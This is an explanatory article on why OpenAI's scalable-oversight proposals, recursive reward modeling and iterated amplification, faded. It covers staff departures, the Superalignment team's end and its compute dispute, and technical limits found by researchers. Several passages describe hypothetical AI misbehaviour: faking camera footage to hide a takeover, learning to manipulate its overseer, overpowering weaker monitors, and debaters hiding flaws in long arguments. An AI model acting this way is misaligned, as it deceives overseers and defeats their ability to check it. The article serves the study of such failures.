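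Generalization had become more prominent since the previous December, when Leike argued that researchers should try hard to avoid relying on it at all, because without evaluation they would be "flying blind" about whether it was still working. He wanted people to be able to trace every hard judgment back to ones they had made themselves, through as many levels of assistance as necessary. Studying generalization was compatible with this goal, but it also gave the team another option if they could not build that chain of judgments.

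The announcement referred only to "scalable oversight" and didn't name recursive reward modeling or iterated amplification. In the interview that month, Leike gave debate, recursive reward modeling, iterated distillation and amplification, and a related proposal called automated market making as typical examples of scalable oversight. In less than a year, recursive reward modeling had gone from the basis of OpenAI's main direction to one of several examples, while Leike, its lead author, was still in charge of the work. The change of wording alone doesn't show that the research had changed, because the purpose of recursive reward modeling had always been to use AI to help people evaluate AI.

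## The view that the plan lapsed because its people left

Leike, Schulman and Wu, who wrote OpenAI's August 2022 plan, had all left the company within two years of publishing it. Wu had also led the book-summary project. William Saunders, who was lead author on the critiques paper, had left by then too. On the simplest account, OpenAI stopped pursuing the two proposals because few people who wanted to pursue them remained.

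This view fits how OpenAI chose its research at the time. Jacob Hilton, an employee who had worked on WebGPT, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that executives controlled staffing and resources but largely left specific research directions to the researchers. He counted about 30 people doing alignment research and about 100 working to make models more capable. In a group that small, one or two people could decide whether work on a method continued. Hilton added a note in March 2026 that many of the post's claims no longer held, so it is evidence only about OpenAI in 2022.

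OpenAI had already lost one line of research this way. Chris Olah led its interpretability work until he left to co-found Anthropic, and most of that work then stopped. According to Hilton, several members of Olah's team stayed at OpenAI, but most switched to other subjects. OpenAI returned to the subject in 2023, when its Superalignment team included automated interpretability in its plans.

### Who left, and when

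The first departures came at the end of 2020, when a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, who had co-written the papers on amplification and debate. Christiano, who led the main alignment group, left early in 2021 to pursue his own research.

That group had seven members at the end of 2020, when it was called the Reflection team, and OpenAI later renamed it the Alignment team. According to Hilton's count, none of the seven were at Anthropic by August 2022, and four were still at OpenAI. The count leaves out senior people like Amodei who had supported the work from elsewhere in the company, and Hilton later cautioned that it did not give a complete picture of the split.

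More researchers left in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024) lists seven safety researchers who left within about six months, ending with Sutskever and Leike in May. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), published in late August, names eight more but doesn't say when each left. The table covers those most closely connected with the two proposals or the Superalignment team's research.

| Person | Connection | Left OpenAI |
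|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-author of the amplification and debate papers | End of 2020 |
| Paul Christiano | Lead author of the amplification paper; co-manager of the book-summary project | Early 2021 |
| William Saunders | Lead author of the critiques paper; member of the Superalignment team | Resigned 15 February 2024 |
| Ryan Lowe | Co-author of the book-summary paper | By May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | Announced 14 May 2024 |
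| Jan Leike | Lead author of the recursive reward modeling paper; co-author of the 2022 plan; co-leader of the Superalignment team | Last day 16 May 2024 |
| Jeffrey Wu | Lead author of the book-summary paper; co-author of the 2022 plan | By late August 2024 |
| John Schulman | Co-author of the 2022 plan | By late August 2024 |
| Steven Bills | Co-author of the critiques paper | By late August 2024 |
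| Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Authors of the team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization | By late August 2024 |

Goldman's figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He said about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of future AGI systems and only about 16 remained. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up," and said he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

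### The end of the Superalignment team

The team's position was weak from the start because Sutskever, one of its two leaders, was in conflict with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who controlled its budget. Sutskever told a court in May 2026 that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the board voted to do so in November 2023, which means he was already considering it when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. He had also spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman was dishonest, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

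Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part and stepped down from the board. He kept his job but never returned to work, according to sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). According to some reports, he still co-led the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. If they are right, Leike ran the team alone for its last six months.

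The team shrank during those months. Saunders resigned in February. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, had left by mid-May, and OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Pavel Izmailov, another author of the weak-to-strong paper, had also left.

The team broke up over four days. On Tuesday, 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Within hours Leike posted "I resigned," with no explanation. His last day was Thursday. On Friday he published his reasons, and Wired and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Kahn reported that the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs at OpenAI. According to Quartz, OpenAI told Wired that its other research efforts would absorb the team's work. The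 team had lasted a little over ten months of a planned four years.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that they had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more effort preparing for its next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder and harder. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

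Sutskever gave different reasons. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and mentioned a new project that was personally meaningful to him. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported that in an October 2025 deposition he again attributed his departure to "a big new vision." By then he had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

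### The dispute over computing power

Training and testing large models takes a lot of computing power, so a research team without enough of it has to give up its more ambitious experiments. When OpenAI announced its commitment, Leike wrote that 20 percent was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI budgeted its computing power every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets to start new projects. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, although the team's total budget never came near the promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

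Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. With Sutskever sidelined, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its budget. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning. If so, the failed attempt can't have started the shortage, and OpenAI may never have planned to spend as much as people had expected.

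Two former members of the team have made similar complaints under their own names. Leike did so in his resignation thread, and in September 2024 Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed." The anonymous accounts may overlap with these, because Kahn's half-dozen sources were all people familiar with the team's work. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing their shares in the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that penalty and was removing it.

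It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge. The first sentence of its announcement introduced both the new team and the 20 percent, which suggested that the computing power was for the team, but OpenAI went on to dedicate it to the wider problem. The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth.

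A group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honor the pledge (*Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office). OpenAI answered in the summer of 2024 that it was still upholding the pledge. In a post on 1 August, Altman described it as a commitment of at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company" (reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*).

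Altman's version is broader than the original. In July 2023 OpenAI had said that the Superalignment effort would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If the 20 percent covers all safety work, OpenAI could meet it partly with safety work on ChatGPT. OpenAI could also still meet the pledge as literally worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and it never set a yearly minimum. None of this would have helped the team in 2024, when it needed computing power for its experiments.

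### Who took over the research

OpenAI made Schulman responsible for research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), which cited Wired. As a co-author of the 2022 plan, he was about as well placed as anyone to continue it. But he too had left by late August, so in about three months OpenAI lost both the plan's main advocate and the co-author who had taken over from him. These departures are some of the better evidence for the organizational account.

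Some of the work probably continued. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI presented the change as bringing the researchers into its broader research organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training the main models may find it easier to get their methods used, but harder to protect a project that will not help the next product.

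OpenAI created a later group, the Mission Alignment team, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Its job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so it was not a successor, despite its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team had seven employees when OpenAI broke it up and moved them elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly assigned iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling to any team after May 2024. This is only modest evidence that the work stopped. The company had not assigned either method by name even to the Superalignment team, and a group working on scalable oversight could have used recursive reward modeling without announcing it.

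### How much the departures explain

Recursive reward modeling was at the center of OpenAI's alignment plan more than a year after Christiano left, so losing the lead author of one of the proposals was not enough to end this line of research there.

Leike arrived at OpenAI at about the time Christiano left, and the method OpenAI favored changed from Christiano's imitation method to Leike's own proposal. This is what one would expect if research directions depended on who led them. But Leike also had a technical objection to imitation, and Christiano had technical reasons of his own for changing direction, so the sequence of events also fits a technical explanation.

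People may also have left because the plan had already lost support. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop." Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. If the leadership already held that view in 2023, the team's work would have suffered even if everyone had stayed. Leike's complaint about priorities fits this explanation. On this account, the cause is still organizational, but the departures are partly a result of the lost support, and a successor who shared Leike's beliefs would have met the same refusals.

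Peter Salib, a law professor, argued for an organizational cause by ruling out alternatives. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), he considered whether the team had become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had learned to make its systems safe or because it had found that they would never be dangerous. In that case, the team's two leaders would have been trying to stay relevant in an obsolete division. He found this implausible because both could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. His argument works well against the idea that the problem had gone away, but it does not address the possibility that the problem remained and the team's methods were stalling.

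Leike never said he left because the research was going badly. In his farewell thread he listed the first scalable oversight of large language models among his team's achievements and said more exciting work was coming out soon. An agreement not to criticize OpenAI would hardly have stopped him from criticizing his own method. But he was resigning over priorities and resources and had little reason to add that the research was going badly, so his silence is only weak evidence that it was going well. Saunders testified that no one knows how to keep AGI systems safe and under control, and that the team, whose job was to develop new approaches, had to "figure it out as we went along." He did not say that any particular approach had failed.

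The shortage of computing power can explain why the team did less than it had planned, but it does not explain well why one method lost ground to another, because it affected the whole team. Kahn's sources did not identify the projects that executives turned down. Recursive reward modeling may have suffered more than most, since it requires a newly trained assistant at every step, but nobody has said publicly that it did. The departures also took people from both the older line of research and the newer one, weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and Kirchner had worked on.

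The dates also count against this view. OpenAI had stopped naming recursive reward modeling in its main statement of plans by July 2023, when Leike, Schulman and Wu all still worked there. Their departures cannot have caused that change, though they may help explain why nobody reversed it.

Departures from OpenAI also don't explain why the plan faded elsewhere. Recursive reward modeling came from DeepMind, where Leike's co-authors could have continued it after he left. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue working on scalable oversight, with a new team and another company's computing power. If the method had lacked only people and resources at OpenAI, it should have had a second chance at Anthropic.

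## The view that the authors had already found technical limits

Christiano already thought amplification needed fundamental additions when he published the main paper on it in October 2018, more than two years before he left OpenAI. In 2021, replying to readers of his essays, he recalled that he had thought until mid-2017 that something like iterated amplification might work without many large changes, but had changed his mind by early 2018. On this account, the researchers had revised their proposals for technical reasons well before the departures of 2024.

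Most of the evidence is in forum posts and comments, and some of it depends on Christiano's memory. He said that his essays from around 2020 largely set out views he already held. Dated records partly support this. A reader raised one of the main problems, about translation, in 2016, and a prize Christiano ran in 2018 for criticisms of amplification drew related objections.

His standard for a limit was also unusually strict. In *My research methodology* (2021), he described looking for a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends with an AI system deceiving people and resisting correction. The method had to be competitive, meaning that its users wouldn't fall behind people who ignored safety. He alternated between proposing a method and inventing a way for it to fail, and even an unlikely failure counted. He estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method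 that survived this process.

By that standard, a method has a limit if it could go badly wrong in some situation, even an exotic one. An engineer might accept the same method if the situation seemed unlikely. At OpenAI, Christiano discussed his worries with Geoffrey Irving, the debate paper's lead author, who was never as concerned. Christiano put this down partly to their different standards, since Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

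### Knowledge that small questions cannot reach

Christiano's translation case, from *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), involves a language model trained on large amounts of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the text comes with a translation, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each, so it seems to know enough to translate between them, or at least to explain roughly what a Klingon phrase means. RLHF can't elicit this knowledge, because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two translations is better.

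Splitting the question up doesn't help much. Suppose one copy of the model says that "qapla" means "great success" and another says it means "minor success." The evidence for either meaning is spread over many sentences, each of which counts only slightly. To use any one of them, a person has to know what its other words mean, and those may be just as hard as "qapla". The model may not be able to point to the right sentences either, just as people who speak a second language can't list all the texts and conversations that taught them a word.

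Christiano had once hoped that a tree of questions could do the learning itself. One person might ask for a summary of the evidence in each half of the Klingon library, the people below would split their halves again, and the results would come back up the tree. By 2021 he saw the intermediate results as the big problem, because they would be too large for the model to memorize and would take too much computation to recompute for every question. This rules out trees that would be practical to run, but he conceded that nobody had written up a clean argument that the approach could not work.

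He called such knowledge inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. People can easily check a model's predictions of what Alice will say next. The model may also contain a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of that. Training the model to give plausible reports might only teach it to give the ones its trainers find easiest to believe.

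*My research methodology* turns this into a story about how amplification could fail. An AI system learns how the world works by watching a huge amount of video. It can then predict events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a distant computer. People who refuse to use these valuable predictions lose out to competitors who use them. But if people use them, the system may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show everyone reassuring but false footage. The overseer's assistants can't warn anyone, because the facts they would need never reached them through the tree of questions.

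The essay applies this story to debate and recursive reward modeling as well as amplification, since all three rely on assistants to notice what people miss. The story is hypothetical, but Christiano pointed out that GPT had already learned plenty that any given rater would not know. Most of that knowledge had come from other people at that stage, so a company could in principle hire a rater who had it. That stops working once models discover things for themselves, for example by writing code and learning what works.

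### Arguments too large to check

The limit on tree size came from experiments on debate. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, told Filan in April 2021 that debate was closely related to iterated amplification. Both depend on a large tree of reasoning, of which people see only a small part. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found tricks, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop several of these tricks, but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

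An obfuscated argument is long and contains a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had managed to break into its prime factors. There are quick tests which prove that such a number has smaller factors without finding them, and the honest debater presents one. The dishonest debater claims that the number has none, picks some value X, and offers two steps:

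1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one step must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every small claim will be true. When the honest debater says there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one can say the same about the honest proof. The judge sees two complicated arguments in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct.

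Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this case to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more about the physics debates, where a dishonest debater could choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many such choices, the debater would either be defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that the arguments looked much like honest ones.

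The size of the problem depends on how many wrong steps it takes to make an argument fail. If a million-step argument depends on every step and has one flaw, checking a thousand random steps will find the flaw about one time in a thousand. If an argument can fail only when at least 1 percent of its steps are wrong, checking 500 random steps will expose a bad one more than 99 percent of the time. Debate can therefore support conclusions whose arguments are either short or robust in this way. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be justifiably 90 percent sure of something without being able to write out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

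This undercut a theoretical hope from 2018. The result that debate could handle any problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater can do only a realistic amount of computation, the judge can trust only what that debater could verify. This corresponds to a much smaller class of problems called MA, in which a solution comes with a proof that a fast checker can confirm using random numbers.

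They thought the same limit might apply to amplification. A person near the top of the tree has to trust answers from below, and nobody can search the whole tree for the one bad answer. In 2021 Christiano still thought the tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could manage alone, though its size now seemed to depend on how capable the models were. Assisted overseers could then judge far more than unaided ones, and the report called the limit quantitative.

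People argued both sides in the experiments, so the results show that a clever person can build such arguments on purpose, but not how often training would lead a model to do it. Researchers have since designed new protocols, including prover-estimator debate, to deal with the problem.

### How small errors add up

A tree can also give wrong answers when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. If a final answer depends on 64 subanswers, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 percent. In a training loop where each question depends on two from the round before, accuracy falls from 99 percent to 98, 96, 92, 85, 72 and then 53 percent after six rounds.

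That calculation assumes that every mistake matters and that training passes each one on unchanged. But if the mistakes are random, the model may learn the rule behind the correct answers during distillation and become more accurate than its training data. The 2018 paper's results are consistent with this, since the model solved all five toy tasks despite small errors in its training answers, though each task had an exact rule to learn.

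Voting would also help if mistakes were independent. Taking the majority answer of three copies would raise the accuracy of each subanswer from 99 percent to about 99.97 percent, and the chance of getting all 64 right to about 98 percent. But copies of a single model are likely to share misconceptions, and neither voting nor distillation removes a mistake that every copy makes. The overseer can also ask for arguments that tolerate a few errors. For example, an estimate of a city's transit use that averages many rough figures can still be roughly right if one figure is wrong, unlike a mathematical proof, which fails if any step is wrong.

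Errors in what a model is trying to do may be harder to contain than errors of fact. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) objected to the idea that each round "preserves" alignment. Each new model takes on harder tasks and has more ways of carrying them out, so showing that it would behave well on the old tasks with the old options isn't enough. In one of the essay's examples, a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops at the first one they like. Distillation then favors whatever gets approval fastest. After a few rounds, the model may have become very good at manipulating the person, who has only copies of the same model to help them notice the manipulation.

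A commenter replied that Christiano hoped the early models would learn to be helpful and to keep the user in control, and didn't expect them to fully understand human values. Learning this might survive small errors better. The commenter added that this advantage could turn out to be illusory, and neither side had experimental evidence.

### Ought's experiments with people

Amplification depends on people being able to split real problems into parts. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces that different people or models solve separately. Ought, a nonprofit research group, ran the main tests of this hypothesis, using human participants and no machine learning. Christiano was on Ought's board, as Filan mentioned when introducing him in a later interview. Evans, who worked on the experiments, described them as a way to learn whether amplification,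 debate and related approaches were viable.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment with movie reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims, each backed by quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the whole claim failed if any step was weak.

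| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 69% | 42% |

With the larger trees, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. This was somewhat encouraging because Ought cared most about keeping false claims out. But the researchers had chosen the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules lowered the accuracy to between 55 and 67 percent. They could not tell whether the larger trees were better than the smaller ones. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Trees averaged about four steps, so even a modest error rate compounds. If judges accept each sound step 80 percent of the time, a sound four-step tree passes only 41 percent of the time.

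Some of the mistakes resemble the translation problem. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats," which sound like descriptions of teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, because one had graduated from college, among other hints. But the hints were spread over the review, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. In other cases the steps were still too complicated, and judges didn't notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing.

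Ought concluded that judging arguments piece by piece could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was "brittle in its current form," even for arguments of only a few steps. It did not conclude that factored cognition had failed, and it expected larger trees, better instructions and a wider range of evidence to improve the results, though it had not yet tried its proposed fixes.

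*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans posted on LessWrong in July 2020, describes a different experiment with less encouraging results. Programmers worked on math puzzles one after another, and each had a few minutes and could leave notes for the next person. According to a secondhand account from one participant, people spent most of their time catching up, repeated one another's work, and made little cumulative progress. Eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

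Ought finished its experiments on judging arguments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, originally a tool for forecasters. Readers later asked what had happened to the factored cognition work and what that meant for amplification. The change of direction is only weak evidence of failure, because Ought presented Elicit as another way to automate open-ended reasoning.

#### Whether the pieces have to be tiny

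Defenders of amplification replied that the method only needs a team of copies to do somewhat better than one copy, so the problem doesn't have to be split into tiny pieces. Each copy could work for an hour on a large part of the problem, with all the background available. One researcher who remained hopeful about amplification had predicted that the relay would go badly with ten minutes per person, and said he would have been much more optimistic with thirty.

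Critics answered that people in real organizations have far more than ten minutes and still split their work badly. In one engineer's experience, ten people can design a better gadget than one person, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to understand much the same things. Defenders expected copies of a model to do better than a company because they would share goals and could all learn the same elaborate procedure for working together.

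Using small pieces made experiments easier, but it also had a safety purpose. Some versions of amplification restrict how much each worker sees, because it is harder to hide a manipulative message in one short question than in a long document. During Christiano's 2018 prize, a critic argued that a system using pieces small enough to be safe might not match the best AI of its day, and that making the pieces large enough to match it would remove much of the protection.

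Using larger pieces therefore answers the objection from Ought's results but is somewhat less safe. It also makes the idea harder to test, since a small group of volunteers can't show what would happen after many rounds of training. The movie review and relay experiments don't rule out that amplification could work with long tasks and capable models.

### What Christiano tried next

Christiano designed his next proposal, imitative generalization, for the kind of knowledge in the Klingon example. Instead of searching for any model that predicts the data, even one that nobody can understand, as ordinary training does, it searches for explanations that a person can understand and use to make the predictions. For translation, a helper model explains Klingon phrases to a person, who tries to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Training adjusts the helper until the person's guesses are good.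 The person then uses the same explanations to judge translations, and those judgments train a translation model.

Roughly, training looks for the explanation z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the explanation z before seeing the data. Each term in the sum measures how well a person using z can predict the data point yᵢ from its context xᵢ. In the Klingon example, xᵢ is the text so far and yᵢ is the next word. Without P(z), the helper could tell the person which word comes next and explain nothing.

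One reader suggested having two models each write an entire English-Klingon dictionary and letting a judge test both on a random passage. Christiano thought this would take too many resources to repeat throughout training, and that most knowledge of a language doesn't fit in a dictionary. If a model that answers questions replaced the dictionary, and the test were whether its answers help people predict the next word, the result would be essentially his own proposal.

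Imitative generalization keeps much of amplification. A person's judgment is still the standard, and assistants trained by amplification or debate may help the person understand an explanation too large to read. Christiano described imitative generalization and amplification as closely continuous and resting on very similar assumptions, and said that the tree of people consulting one another limits both in basically the same way. Unlike in amplification, people learn from the data through explanations, so they no longer have to reconstruct everything by asking smaller questions.

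He soon thought of a way this method could fail too. Suppose the best explanation describes the world entirely in terms of atoms and predicts the data perfectly. Adding the fact that a certain cluster of atoms is a person, or that someone has hacked a camera, won't improve any prediction and can only make the explanation less plausible overall. If a person would give the extra fact a 50 percent chance of being true, adding it lowers the first part of the formula by log 2 and leaves the sum unchanged. Training would therefore leave out the facts that people care about. Christiano realized that this exact scenario was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes itself. But he thought the same thing could happen with any explanation that uses unfamiliar concepts.

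Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, became the focus of Paul Christiano's work at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. ELK starts with a predictor, a model that can forecast, for example, what a security camera will show. Researchers then train a reporter to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They want a direct translator, which answers from the information inside the predictor, but they may get a human simulator, which gives the answers a person watching the same footage would give. If a thief has tampered with the camera, a direct translator reports the theft, while a human simulator reports that everything is fine. The two give the same answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary training can't tell them apart.

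The center offered prizes for ways around this and tested each idea by looking for a counterexample. One proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* relied on human simulators being easy to adapt to many different predictors, which would make them detectable. The counterexample was a simulator with scrambled workings, which would be hard to adapt but could still be simpler than direct translation, so training might produce it. Another idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI system, because direct translation seems to present information in an especially simple and useful form.

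ELK keeps the purpose of amplification but drops most of the mechanism. Barnes and Christiano had described their goal for debate as a way to learn anything that a model knows. Amplification was meant to do this by building up answers from smaller ones, while ELK aims to get the answer from the model directly. ELK also kept Christiano's testing method, in which researchers look for any case where a proposal would fail.

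### Why recursive reward modeling was a different case

Christiano told a reader in 2021 that recursive reward modeling could avoid some of amplification's limits, because the overseer judges actions by their results. Suppose a model proposes a business plan based on an intuition it can't explain. Under amplification, the overseer would have to reach the same conclusion through questions that people can follow. With recursive reward modeling, the company could carry out the plan, and the overseer could judge the results with help from other models.

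He thought this traded one problem for another. The models that help with evaluation must together keep a stronger model in check. If it can fool or overpower them, the result could be catastrophic, and reviewing its actions afterwards would be too late. He expected that in practice people would also examine plans beforehand and block any that looked dangerous. That leaves the case where a strong model can overpower slightly weaker ones with a plan that looks harmless in advance.

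This helps explain why *My research methodology* includes recursive reward modeling among the methods that could fail because of inaccessible information. Judging a model by its results lets it act on knowledge hidden from the overseer, but doesn't reveal that knowledge. If the results shown on a screen are fake, the assistants may score them highly.

Christiano thought it fairly clear that recursive reward modeling would break down in some possible situations, but quite plausible that these would arise only long after AI had transformed the world. He wasn't willing to rely on that in his own research, but he called this a choice of research method and acknowledged that most people cared more about whether an algorithm worked in practice. Leike took the practical side on whether to build recursive reward modeling. He agreed in December 2022 that it would not scale forever, but wrote that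 it didn't have to.

### Whether these limits ended the work

Christiano rejected the simplest version of this account. He told a reader in 2021 that his reason for returning to theory was definitely not that he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He had put theory aside to help start applied work and was now going back to it. In *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer session that spring, he said he had left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, as he had generally expected to do eventually, and that OpenAI was not the best place for that work.

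He did not give up on amplification either. In 2020 he wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution on its own, because each would eventually run into knowledge it could not reach. But he also called amplification by far the best concrete alignment strategy to start scaling up, and told a reader that the essay did not mean he had become more pessimistic about it. In 2021 he still called it a plausible way to train AI systems that surpass people, though he said nobody had fully worked it out and every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way.

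These statements are compatible with Christiano having found serious limits. He said he could always imagine amplification failing, and he had written about some of the problems before 2018. He changed his mind about how much it would take to fix them. He didn't see a clear line between making large changes to an algorithm and replacing it, so the move to imitative generalization could count as either.

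The technical account explains Christiano's own research well, but OpenAI's less well. Christiano helped manage the book-summary project, published in 2021, years after he had concluded that amplification needed something more. In their report on obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano thank John Schulman and Jeff Wu for helpful conversations. Less than two years later, Schulman and Wu joined Leike in making recursive reward modeling the basis of OpenAI's main work on assisted evaluation.

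## The view that the ideas continue under other names

The third account, unlike those based on departures and technical limits, is that work on the two proposals never stopped. AI companies now use models to criticize and grade the work of other models during training, and to help the people who review it. Some writers also see iterated amplification in the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If these practices are new forms of the old proposals, the names may have fallen out of use because the methods became common.

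Two places to check are Anthropic, where Leike went after OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, where he had worked on recursive reward modeling.

### Leike's group at Anthropic

Leike co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He describes the team's work as research on how to align an automated alignment researcher, which was also his goal at OpenAI. The team works on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). He still wants to solve the problem of training AI systems on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly. He lists the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling among his selected publications but doesn't name the method as part of the team's current work.

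In April 2026 Anthropic used "scalable oversight" to mean the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people. It was announcing a study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The 2018 proposals try to improve the overseer's judgment, while weak-to-strong training leaves the overseer as it is and relies on the strong model to generalize well from flawed labels. An old name is being used for a newer method, which is the reverse of what the continuity account predicts.

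The study itself is closer to OpenAI's 2022 plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, built AI agents that propose ideas for weak-to-strong training, run the experiments and refine the results. The agents outperformed human researchers, so the group had a working automated alignment researcher for this one problem.

Under the 2022 plan, recursive reward modeling was supposed to help people judge such a system's work. When the work is on weak-to-strong generalization, a score can replace most of that judgment. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike noted that researchers can measure progress on this problem by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, and a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90 percent. A method that reaches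 81 percent has recovered 70 percent of the gap. This calculation works only on questions for which researchers already have the correct answers.

For research without such a score, Leike suggested writing a detailed rubric and revising it until models find it hard to exploit. He also wrote that his group had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks," the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. Recursive reward modeling was meant for tasks like these, so the group was still working on the original problem, though Leike didn't say which methods it had tried.

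### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

Jain, Bridgers et al. (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that their colleagues at DeepMind introduced the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean overseeing a very large number of cases. That second meaning is close to what the older term meant in 2016.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal as making a person's feedback on an AI system's output as good as it would be if the person understood every reason the system had for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Even expert lawyers, for example, would need a very long time to check a legal contract several thousand pages long, but a second AI system could point to a problem in a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether it was a real flaw. The assistants in the 2018 novel example divide the work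 in much the same way.

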